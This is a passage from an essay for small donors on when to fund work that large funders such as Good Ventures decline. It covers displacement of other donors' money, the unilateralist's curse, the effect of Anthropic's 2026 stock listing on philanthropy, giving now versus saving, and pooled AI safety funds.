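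Moskovitz wrote in online comments under his own name that he spent some energy on nearly every area his money supported, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. For example, he wasn't yet convinced that insect welfare deserved money ahead of work on chickens, cows and pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over. National political work also made him anxious because he feared retribution, but he believed in that work enough to put up with the anxiety.

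He also felt responsible for what his money funded. He objected when people described the whole matter as a worry about reputation, and wrote that he didn't want to find out that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

Reputation did play a part. In another comment, Moskovitz wrote that he generally thought the dropped areas were valuable in expectation, but that they had downsides for the whole effective altruism movement. Research on conscious AI, for instance, might lead people to think that worries about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later retracted part of this comment because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with, and clarified that he wasn't arguing against the research itself.

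Someone suggested that Good Ventures could avoid the blame by endowing an independent grantmaker. Moskovitz said he had once proposed this himself, and his team had told him it was naive. As an example, he said that in 2019 they had funded a group for unrelated work, and it later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city still held Moskovitz responsible for Boudin, although he hadn't voted for him.

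Open Philanthropy's staff didn't all share his doubts. They had wanted to explore the moral status of AI systems before Good Ventures ruled it out, so other donors could infer very little from the refusal about the quality of that research. Open Philanthropy also expected to set a higher bar for grants that would take up Good Ventures' limited attention, which would leave better opportunities for other donors.

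### Research on digital minds

When a reader asked Levin which areas he had in mind for small donors, he named some kinds of policy advocacy and research on moral status. Researchers in the second area, often called digital minds, study whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally, and what people should do if they might.

In 2024 the field was short of money. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that Good Ventures' withdrawal had cost it significant funding for digital sentience. It had replaced some of the money but had no long-term commitments.

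Other funders then entered the area. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a consortium run by Longview Philanthropy with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Good Ventures reopened the area to Coefficient Giving's recommendations in October 2025, as *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the field, also notes. The review mentions the Astera Institute's plan to spend more than $600 million over a decade on how the brain produces conscious experience, though this is neuroscience and may do little for groups that study AI.

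By July 2026 Longview, which now has a Digital Minds Fund, was running another funding round. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year. It described the small number of people in the field as the main bottleneck. A donor who pays a newcomer's living costs might therefore help ease that shortage, but could also displace Longview's money. For its career fellowships, Longview gives priority to people who couldn't easily do the work without its support, so an applicant with $20,000 from a friend may become a lower priority. It would be safer to wait for Longview's decision and then offer the money to someone it turned down.

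Some work is hard to fund even with Longview's digital minds grants. Longview prefers open-minded research to advocacy for one view, is less likely to fund philosophy of mind that doesn't bear on practical questions, and can't make grants in every country. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026) highlights the question of whether an AI system could experience something as good or bad, which has had far less attention than whether it could be conscious at all. But Longview wants to fund work on that question, so a small gift there may well displace its money.

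### Right-leaning policy groups

In late 2024 Muehlhauser tried to correct some rumours about what Open Philanthropy supported, explaining in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The boundary was fuzzy, and Good Ventures still paid for plenty of work that involved talking to Republicans. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for the work it declined, but his team had searched for years and found only a few projects it thought good enough to recommend.

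Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, disagreed. He thought Muehlhauser's team didn't meet most of the people who could do this work well, partly because of choices Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made. He also argued that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so founders had a strong reason to stay away from the political right. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong.

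Later numbers fit Muehlhauser's account better. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, described a major change of direction as Open Philanthropy began to work with other funders at scale. Those funders supplied about a fifth of its giving in 2025. But Habryka was writing about 2024 and wanted to count only money that Open Philanthropy had caused others to give.

Since October 2025 Good Ventures has also considered a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. So in late 2026 groups doing this work can seek funding from Good Ventures for some projects, from Coefficient's other donors, and from funders such as SFF. There doesn't seem to be a public total for this funding. If Muehlhauser is right that good projects are scarcer than money, another $1,000 for an established think tank won't add much. The same $1,000 might do more if it let a conservative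 policy expert take two weeks off to write a proposal for a new group. If Habryka is right, that expert may not know that anyone would fund it.

### Campaigns for a pause

Groups that want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI have more trouble getting money from large funders. According to the 2026 post on lobbying, Coefficient Giving worries about its reputation when a group opposes particular companies, and a pause campaign opposes all of them.

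Muehlhauser wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make their case loudly and often. He thought the lack of political will was the biggest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he thought most concrete progress came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, and that public argument was only a small part of what was needed. A grantmaker with these views could want a public campaign to succeed and still rank it below quieter work.

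Jaan Tallinn is the most visible large donor with a strong interest in restricting AI. His published priorities include speed limits on development, veto committees and off-switches. In its 2024 round, SFF gave $1.6 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had no money from Open Philanthropy. It is hard to tell from public grant lists how much such money reaches campaigns for an outright pause. Individual donors probably still matter more to these campaigns than to most AI safety groups, and *f* is probably low unless the campaign has a pending application to Tallinn's funds.

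The value of the work is less certain. Some people who favour strong regulation fear that calls for a pause will turn AI safety into a partisan cause and make milder laws harder to pass. Others think such calls make milder laws look moderate. A donor who can't decide between these views doesn't know whether *v* is positive.

### Nuclear risk after MacArthur

Now that MacArthur has left the field, Carnegie and Longview are among the main philanthropic funders of nuclear security. Good Ventures has never made nuclear security one of its official areas. Todd attributes this to it being less cost-effective on average than giving to AI directly, but wouldn't be surprised if the field still had some good opportunities.

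That judgement is about the average nuclear project and is weak evidence about any one proposal. The consortium that Carnegie organised with Longview funded about 8% of proposals by cost. If it funds the proposals it rejected at the same rate next time, *f* for a gift to one of them would be about 0.08. A refusal from the consortium is also weaker evidence against a proposal than a refusal from Coefficient, because the consortium ran out of money long before it ran out of promising proposals. A donor who agrees with Good Ventures about AI may still prefer to fund AI work, but one who cares most about nuclear war has many neglected proposals to choose from.

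### How Moskovitz's money can reach work he avoids

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, is on Todd's list, but Moskovitz tentatively agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of its new programme, Lightcone Commons, and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it. Habryka (2026) explained in *Lightcone Commons* that each funder decides where their own money goes, and nobody can block a grant someone else wants to make.

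Funders who like the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose Tallinn has $10 million to give, Moskovitz has $5 million, and both want to support a $300,000 project. Tallinn pays $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. Without Moskovitz, Tallinn would have paid the full $300,000, so he has another $100,000 for projects that Moskovitz would never choose. Moskovitz's contribution displaces Tallinn's money into areas that Moskovitz avoids, though Moskovitz himself doesn't pay for anything he dislikes.

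The same may have happened at SFF, where most of this year's growth came from Moskovitz's money. His arrival could help excluded groups only if it freed some of Tallinn's money for them.

Most individuals can't join Lightcone Commons, which is for people who give at least $100,000 a year, but their gifts can still affect the grants made there. If someone gives $1,000 to a group that Tallinn planned to support through it, Tallinn may give the group slightly less. A donor should find out whether a group has applied to Lightcone Commons before assuming that *f* is 0 because Good Ventures has left the area.

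### Why the funder said no

A funder may decline a project because of reputational concerns, a shortage of staff, its own values, or a belief that the work is poor or harmful. Funders often have several of these reasons at once, as Good Ventures did, and each has different implications for other donors.

Reputational harm can depend on who the donor is or on the work itself. San Franciscans blamed Moskovitz for Boudin because he was rich and well known, and nobody would have cared about an unknown donor giving the same group $1,000. A small donor can ignore that kind of harm. But if a protest makes everyone who worries about AI look foolish, the harm is the same whoever funded it, and the donor should subtract it from *v*.

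If the funder refused because it lacked staff, the refusal is almost no evidence about the project and may be temporary. Good Ventures reopened digital minds research to funding about sixteen months after leaving the area. A group that had survived on small donations could then apply for a grant, perhaps a smaller one if it still had savings. So *f* may be near 0 this year and higher later.

Small donors have the clearest case for funding work that a large funder declines when their values differ from the funder's. Someone who cares deeply about insects has no reason to give less because Moskovitz has doubts about them. But donors can easily mistake a factual disagreement for one about values. Two people may care equally about future generations and disagree only on whether a particular campaign would help them.

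A funder's refusal is hardest to discount when it is based on the merits of the work. Todd mentioned that Open Philanthropy had decided against most "agent foundations" research, which uses mathematics to study how an ideal decision-maker would reason. Work below a funder's bar can still be a good use of a small donation. If the bar is 6 units of good per dollar and a project does 5, a gift to it does slightly more good than a fully displaced gift, which does 4.8. But if the funder refused because it thought the project would do harm, the donor needs a specific reason to think the funder was wrong.

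### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five donors independently consider a project that would do more harm than good, such as a biology study that would publish details useful to a terrorist. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to fund it, and any of them could pay for it alone. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one funds it is about 67%. With ten donors, that chance rises to about 89%.

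When any one person can go ahead with a project, the decision falls to whoever has the highest opinion of it, and that person is likely to be overrating it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. They recommended that people move towards what the group would decide together. Donors could discuss the project, take a vote, or each allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic person in the group.

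Voting prevents most of the harm, but it also stops some good projects. In the table, each donor is assumed to have a 60% chance of recognising a good project.

| Rule | Chance of funding the harmful project | Chance of funding the good project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one donor can fund it | 67% | 99% |
| At least three of the five must agree | 6% | 68% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 8% |

If a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good, the majority rule is better than letting any donor go ahead only when more than a third of the projects are harmful. The curse is therefore a strong argument for caution in biosecurity, where one publication could do lasting damage. It is a weak argument against funding a philosopher to study AI consciousness, where the most likely failure is a paper that adds little.

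A small donor is also less likely to be able to fund a project alone. If a campaign needs $50,000 to start, fifty people giving $1,000 each would all have to make the mistake of funding it, though they could easily do so after reading the same persuasive post.

### When every funder is cautious

The 67% figure assumes that the donors make mistakes independently. Large funders in this field share advisers and grantees, and several now share Moskovitz's money. They may also fear similar embarrassments. If the five donors always reached the same decision, the harmful project's chance of funding would fall from 67% to 20%, but the good project's chance would also fall, from 99% to 60%.

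A sixth donor who thinks independently raises the good project's chance to 84% and the harmful project's to 36%. If good and harmful projects are equally common and matter equally, the extra donor does more good than harm. A donor who adopted every large funder's caution would give up that benefit.

Digital minds research is a fairly good example. After Good Ventures withdrew in 2024, other funders soon moved in and Good Ventures itself became willing to return, so it would have been a mistake to read the withdrawal as evidence that the research was bad. This is easier to see in hindsight, and nobody keeps a list of the areas that funders were right to leave.

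### Asking for the reason

A refusal can mean many things, so it helps to ask why it happened. Suppose half of the projects in an area are good and half are harmful, and donors judge them as accurately as in the table. A project that a donor likes after studying it has a 75% chance of being good. Then the donor learns that four funders turned it down. If all four studied it and decided independently, the chance falls to 16%. If only one studied it and the others had no time or had ruled out the whole area, the chance is still 60%. If a good project would help as much as a harmful one would hurt, the gift is a bad idea at 16% and a reasonable one at 60%.

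The applicant can usually forward the rejection, but funders often send polite letters with no explanation, and an applicant may interpret the letter favourably. So the donor should also write to the funder. The funder may be unwilling to discuss the details of an application, but it can more easily say whether it would be unhappy if someone else paid for the project. If it merely ranked the project below its bar, it can say no without criticising anyone. The question also gives a funder that thought the project dangerous a chance to say so. Good Ventures answered in advance in 2024, when it said it hoped other donors would take up some of the opportunities it was leaving.

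## Giving before new donors from AI companies arrive

Many people who could fund the areas that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 have since become rich by working at AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees have promised to give away much of their stake. A small donor could give as much as possible before that money arrives, or save and wait to see what the new donors don't fund.

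### Promises, available money and grants

An Associated Press report on KSL's website values the founders' pledges at $112 billion. The employee figures below are TechCrunch estimates, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. They assume a share price of about $95.

| Source | Promise | Rough value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the offer price | The pledges aren't legally binding |
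| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | $71 billion at the offer price | In October, Anthropic had yet to explain how it would govern the fund |
| Anthropic employees | Shares for charities they choose | $23 billion | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those gifts | More than 550 million shares | $53 billion | It depends on employees keeping their pledges |
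| OpenAI Foundation | Grants across several programmes | $25 billion | The foundation has set no deadline |

Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, put the total at roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, or about $300 billion at the offer price. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each that a newer employee gives. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part.

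The value of these promises changes with the share price. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $82 five days later, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). On December 3 they closed at a record $121.04, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. The founders' pledges were therefore worth about $111 billion at $82 a share and $163 billion at the record close nine days later. The difference is about fifty times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

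Much less of this money is available to give. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. Donors may also put the proceeds into a donor-advised fund. They get the tax deduction immediately, but US law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity.

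Little of the money Anthropic has publicly committed so far is for catastrophic risk. It set aside $200 million to study and address AI's effects on workers and gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco. Another programme gives at least 400 nonprofits $10,000 each and free use of Claude, according to Fortune (2026). At least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

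The Public Benefit Fund may not change this much. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses, and says Anthropic's own safety research will stay inside the company. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value. The next threshold is about $124.50 a share, 3% above the December record.

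Olson says the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth $500 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion earlier in 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion. The foundation can't easily spend shares in a private company, and OpenAI may not go public until 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

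The foundation's $25 billion commitment also covers medical research. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is 1% of that commitment. The share could grow because Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, sits on the foundation's board (80,000 Hours, 2026), though one board member's views are weak evidence about a budget.

The largest forecasts cover giving to every cause. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this figure is a model's projection and that nobody has committed the money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated at least $37 billion a year.

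Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the share of the founders' giving that will go to catastrophic risk, and reasonable guesses differ widely. If the founders give away 2% of their $112 billion each year and 5% of that goes to catastrophic risk, that is $112 million a year. If they give away 10% and 30% of that goes to catastrophic risk, it is $3.4 billion a year, more than three times Coefficient's AI safety commitments for 2026.

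### Kaufman's argument for giving early

In December 2025, when an Anthropic listing was still only a press report, Jeff Kaufman considered donating some of his savings on top of the 50% he usually gives. His *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) gives the example of a donor with $200,000 for a charity that will get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If the donor splits the gift evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If the donor gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. Giving the second $100,000 a year early raises this year's budget by 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%.

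When a commenter asked how quickly the value of extra money falls, Kaufman replied that his point was more about smooth growth. He said a charity that grows from $1.2 million to $10 million has a slightly easier time than one that grows from $1.1 million to $10.1 million. He also wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

Kaufman noted that the argument might not hold if Anthropic failed, if it took a long time to go public, or if its employees preferred to fund other things. At the time, a prediction market put the median date for going public at June 2027, and one commenter gave only a 30% chance that it would happen by the end of 2028. Anthropic went public within a year, at about five times the $300 billion valuation Kaufman had used. Its employees' preferences are still mostly unknown.

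Kaufman learned how long a programme takes to grow when he ran the Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's project for detecting outbreaks. SecureBio has already received some of the new money, in a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, so a $1,000 donation to it now adds to a much larger budget than it would have in December 2025.

Early money can also prepare a group to use later money well. New donors will at first have to choose mostly from existing organisations, so a team that starts work this winter could have results to show by the time an Anthropic employee looks for something to fund. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for a possible surge in donations. It secured investments to build a supply chain for the phones that recipients need to get their payments. To prepare for more funding, a small research group might need a bookkeeper or a second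 manager.

Some opportunities will also have passed by the time the new donors give. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and a group that wants to brief its members on a bill needs staff before the bill is drafted. A researcher choosing between jobs this month will have decided by 2028. If dangerous AI systems arrive within two or three years, as some donors expect, money delayed by a lock-up period, a sales plan and a year in a donor-advised fund may do very little.

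One of Kaufman's readers raised the good objection that large funders should already have moved money from years when an extra dollar does less good to years when it does more, until the difference disappears. They seem to be trying, since Coefficient Giving is spending much faster this year. This should narrow the gap between the value of a dollar this year and next, though the shortage of grantmakers probably keeps the gap from closing.

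### $10,000 now or in 18 months

To compare giving now with saving to give later, suppose a research group has a yearly budget of $1 million, and that adding 1% to the budget does the same amount of good whatever the budget's size. Adding 1% now costs $10,000 and does 100,000 units of good, or 10 units per dollar, as in the earlier invented example. If new donors triple the budget within 18 months, adding 1% will cost $30,000, so $10,000 will do a third as much good. A donor who saves the $10,000 at 5% interest will have about $10,760 by then, which will do about 36,000 units of good.

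That comparison is too favourable to giving now, because a new donor might have funded the same work next year. Suppose the $10,000 pays for a dataset that does 100,000 units of good if the group builds it now and 80,000 if the group waits 18 months. If a new donor would have paid for it then, today's gift adds only the 20,000 units from having the dataset sooner. The new donor still has $10,000 to spend elsewhere. If that money also does a third as much good as money does today, it adds 33,000 units, for a total of 53,000.

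| What happens over the 18 months | $10,000 given now | $10,000 saved and given later |
|---|---|---|
| The budget triples, and nobody else would have paid for the dataset | 100,000 | 36,000 |
| The budget triples, and a new donor would have paid for it later | 53,000 | 36,000 |
| The same, but the new donor's freed money does no good | 20,000 | 36,000 |
| The budget stays at $1 million | 100,000 | 107,000 |
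| The budget falls to $500,000 | 100,000 | 213,000 |

If new money arrives, giving now is better unless a new donor would have paid for the same work and would waste the money if that work were already funded. For example, the new donor might leave the money in a donor-advised fund for ten years or give it to a cause that the small donor considers worthless. Displacing next year's money usually does less harm than displacing this year's because a dollar will do less good next year.

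The figures also depend on how fast the value of extra money falls as a budget grows. If good done rises with the square root of the budget, tripling the budget lowers the value of a dollar by only about 42%, and the saved gift does 62,000 units of good. If nobody else would have paid for the dataset, giving now still beats saving, but its lead falls from 64,000 units to 38,000. If a new donor would have paid for it later, the money that donor saves also does more good than in the table, and giving now does about 78,000 units. A group that can hire good people quickly may be closer to this case than to the one in the table.

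The table leaves out the value of preparing for growth. Suppose $10,000 for a bookkeeper gives the group a 10% chance of making good use of an extra $100,000 next year that would otherwise have sat in the bank. At a third of today's value, this adds 33,000 units. But a group that hires for growth may have to lay off staff if the growth never comes, as some organisations did after FTX collapsed.

### If the money comes slowly

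Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks AI donors may give faster than earlier generations of the newly rich because they see both great danger and great promise in AI. But he thinks few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe". A commenter on Kaufman's post expected moderate to heavy disappointment, because people who become rich often find reasons to keep money they had meant to give. Another said they would spread gifts from such a windfall over many years to make full use of the yearly limits on tax deductions.

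Donors also need help to give money away well. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, expected the few dozen AI safety grantmakers to soon be directing more than $1 billion a year. Many new donors will turn to the same advisers, and some will have to wait for advice.

If new money arrives slowly, donors have less reason to hurry, but still little reason to wait. In the row where the budget stays at $1 million, saving the gift does only 7% more good, all of it from interest. Giving now loses 7,000 units if the budget stays flat, whereas waiting loses 64,000 if the budget triples and nobody else would have paid for the dataset. So a donor who knows nothing about the timing, but doubts that funding will shrink, should lean towards giving now.

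But waiting would let a donor learn more. By the middle of 2028, some lists of grants from the new funders should be public, and a small donor could look for good groups that all of them had passed over. To make up for the delay in the table's first row, the donor would have to find a use for each dollar almost three times as good as giving it to the group would be by then. This is possible for someone who follows a narrow field closely, but unlikely for a donor who spends only an afternoon a year on it.

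A donor with cash can also trade with one who can't yet sell their shares. Suppose a small donor mainly supports global health and an Anthropic employee mainly supports AI safety. The small donor gives $10,000 to a safety group now, and the employee gives $10,000 in shares to a malaria charity in the spring. The safety group gets its money months earlier, and if the employee has the three-for-one match, the malaria charity receives $40,000. If the employee had planned to give those shares anyway, the match isn't extra money overall, although it does move money between causes. The trade relies on the employee's promise, which the small donor probably can't enforce.

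### If AI shares crash

The risk of a fall in AI share prices is the best reason to keep some money back. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) for an AI safety strategy summit in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. He published it the next month for the Effective Altruism Forum's Funding Strategy Week. Its first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter shared an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and said they would have guessed higher if anything.

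Suppose a crash would cut the research group's budget to $500,000, and without a crash the budget would triple. For work that nobody else would ever fund, saving the $10,000 is better only if the chance of a crash is above about 36%. For the dataset that a new donor would have paid for later, the threshold is only about 13%, because giving now has a smaller advantage over saving. A 10% chance of a crash is below both thresholds, but it is too close to 13% to be confident that giving now is better for the dataset.

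An 80% crash wouldn't necessarily halve anyone's budget. The founders' pledges would still be worth about $22 billion at a fifth of the offer price, and employees who had sold by then would keep their cash. But safety groups depend on several donors whose fortunes could fall together. Chen suspects Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth in AI. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors in Anthropic but moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation holds mostly OpenAI shares. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

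The weeks after the listing showed how easily these prices can move together. During the November sell-off, Nvidia had its worst week since 2008, and the main US share indexes fell at least 10% from their peaks. In December, *Anthropic Aktie* linked a fall in Anthropic's shares to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below target. A donor who wants a reserve for a crash should keep it in cash or short-term government bonds, because an ordinary share fund could fall at the same time. In the example, a reserve that lost 40% of its value would still do about 128,000 units of good if the budget halved. A donor who works at an AI company may also lose income in the crash, which would make it harder to keep the reserve for giving.

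One of Chen's commenters thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because funding would be worth much less in that world. If AI companies collapse because their systems have stopped improving, the most dangerous systems are presumably further away. If each dollar spent on AI safety in that world does half as much good, whenever the donor gives it, the 36% figure rises to about 53% and the 13% figure to about 24%. This discount doesn't apply to pandemics or nuclear war, because a fall in AI shares wouldn't make either less dangerous. The case for a reserve may therefore be strongest for a biosecurity group that relies on AI fortunes.

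A crash could also happen without any technical slowdown. Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor's system. AI would then be as dangerous as before, and safety groups would have much less money, so a saved dollar would keep its full value.

### What the new donors might fund

Most of the donors haven't announced their plans, so any forecast of where their money will go is conjecture. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to organisations connected to effective altruism. Technical safety research seems the most likely recipient, because many of these donors work alongside the people who do it. One of Kaufman's readers expected funding for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, to surge, and suggested that donors who value it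 pay for training before then.

Animal welfare may also gain. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and has talked to a couple of Anthropic employees. Biosecurity has a reasonable chance of gaining too, given the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio. Nuclear risk has less obvious support among these donors, and Anthropic doesn't include it in its examples of what its fund might do.

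Campaigns for a pause in AI development will probably get little money from the new donors, since they made their fortunes from that development and many still work in it. For similar reasons, the donors may avoid groups that publicly attack Anthropic or OpenAI. Evaluators that refuse AI-company money can't accept much of these donors' money even if they offer it.

Funding for lobbying groups is harder to predict. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving with the shares in its Public Benefit Fund, and one of Kaufman's readers believed that much of the employees' pledged equity must go to 501(c)(3) charities. But employees can use their unpledged shares as they like. Anthropic staff were already giving to candidates when most of their wealth was still on paper, so they may become an important source of campaign money in 2028.

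If these guesses are right, giving early matters most for the work that new donors like. An interpretability group's budget could triple, so a donor who wants to support one should probably give before the spring. A pause campaign is closer to the row where the budget stays at $1 million, so a donor to one loses little by waiting unless a vote or election is coming up.

New donors may also focus mostly on groups in the United States, as another of Kaufman's readers feared. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has basically no money, although the country has hundreds of billionaires. Chinese charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, which makes independent groups hard to fund. A $1,000 gift there would displace almost no other funding, but there might be no legal way to make it.

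## Choosing between direct gifts, pooled funds and donor lotteries

A donor can give directly to an organisation, give to a fund whose managers choose the recipients, or enter a donor lottery. In a lottery, participants pool their money, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes.

| Route | Displacement | Research time | US tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | Depends on the recipient's other funders | The donor does all of it | Deductible only if the recipient is a 501(c)(3) |
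| Pooled fund | Can happen at the fund and again at its grantees | An hour or two to choose a fund | Usually deductible, even if the fund then supports an individual |
| Donor lottery | Depends on what the winner chooses | Almost none, except for the winner | Deductible if a charity holds the pot, which then can't go to a candidate |

### What to ask before a direct gift

An outsider can rarely see how a group's funders size their grants, but the group's staff often have a fair idea. Four questions cover most of what a donor needs:

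- What would the next $10,000 buy? If the money would only add to savings, a funder may deduct it at the next renewal.
- Who else is considering a grant, and when will they decide? If a large application is pending, the gift may only let the work start sooner.
- Does any funder set its grant by the gap that remains? The group may not know the funder's rule, but it will probably remember a funder who asked about its other income and then trimmed an offer.
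- What happened after past gifts? The donor wants to know both what the money achieved and whether anyone else gave less the next year.

A good answer to the first question includes prices. Balsa Research's fundraising letter, published by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), is a useful model, although Balsa campaigns against an American shipping law called the Jones Act and doesn't work on existential risk. With $250,000, Balsa could keep running much as it does now and hire a part-time editor for about $40,000. With $650,000, it could grow as fast as it thinks realistic, adding two analysts at about $150,000 each and a legislative drafter at about $80,000.

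These prices also show where a small gift might do little. If Balsa has raised $250,000 and next wants to hire an analyst for $150,000, another $10,000 covers only a fifteenth of the cost. The gift helps only if other people supply the remaining $140,000, so a donor should ask how likely that is.

In the letter, Balsa is just as frank about how it used past donations. Unusually large donations in 2025 let it hire a policy analyst in Washington, and its output rose. But it had also paid about $60,000 to two teams of academics who hadn't yet produced meaningful results. Balsa's willingness to report this failure makes its account of its successes easier to trust.

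### How displacement works in a pooled fund

Fund managers read many applications that never reach the public. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that individuals who search alone mostly find groups with communications staff and established networks, and that these groups tend to need the money least. It makes an exception for well-informed and well-connected donors. The post is a fundraising appeal, but this argument is convincing, and a donor with only an afternoon for research should probably take it seriously.

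Giving through a fund doesn't avoid displacement. If a billionaire has promised to bring a fund's budget up to $3 million every year, *f* at the fund is 1. Even when *f* at the fund is low, the fund's grantees may have other funders who give less in response. With an *f* of 0.2 at the fund and 0.3 at the grantee, the grantee's budget grows by 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the original gift.

A gift to one fund can also displace another fund's spending. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) says on its giving page that it shares some applicants with the Long-Term Future Fund, so a gift to one is likely to free money at the other, including money for biosecurity. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, but the ARM Fund joined the first round of Lightcone Commons, where funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets.

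Suppose the ARM Fund brings $1 million to a round and Jaan Tallinn brings $10 million. Both want to fund a $220,000 project, so Tallinn pays $200,000 of it. If small donors had given the ARM Fund another $100,000, Tallinn would have paid about $198,200. Over ten such projects he would save about $18,000, which makes *f* about 0.18. He would then spend the savings on other projects in the round, so most donors to the ARM Fund would lose little.

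### Which funds are open in late 2026

Small donors lost two of their main options this year. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers explained that other funders now make many similar grants and that the managers thought their other work was more valuable. Some of the manager's favorite grants, such as those to individuals and companies, had also created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund.

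Longview Philanthropy stopped accepting gifts to its public fund because it thinks it is better at advising major donors. More than 2,000 people had given to the fund in four years, and it had granted more than $3.5 million, or very roughly $1,750 per donor (Longview Philanthropy, *Emerging Challenges Fund*). Longview still runs a private AI fund, but it offers that fund's grant report to people considering gifts of more than $100,000 (Longview Philanthropy, *Frontier AI Fund*).

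| Fund | Open to small gifts? | Recent grants | Payout speed | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | No | Spending its last $3.7M or so | Final grants in late 2026 | Its remaining balance |
| Transformative AI Fund | Yes | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 each | Promises no times yet | About $1M in seed money, from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| ARM Fund | Yes, through every.org | Joined Lightcone Commons' first round | None stated on its giving page | Splits costs there with Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
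| Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund | No | More than $3.5M since 2022 | Final grants in late 2026 | More than 2,000 donors |
| Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund | Yes | In June and July 2026, about $69,000, £38,000 and €8,500 to each of the two closing funds | May hold new gifts until 2027 | Public donations |

The Transformative AI Fund is the nearest replacement for the Long-Term Future Fund. It has a full-time team and accepts applications at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project runs. For now, the fund supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. Its managers warned that replies would be slow during the first months. They promised a quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked people to judge them by those reports, so anyone who donates before reading one is trusting a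 new team without that evidence.

A fund's money can also pass to new managers after people have donated it. About a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money went to start the new fund, although its donors had trusted the old managers. Those managers kept control of the rest, and retired the old name partly so that nobody would credit their record to the new team.

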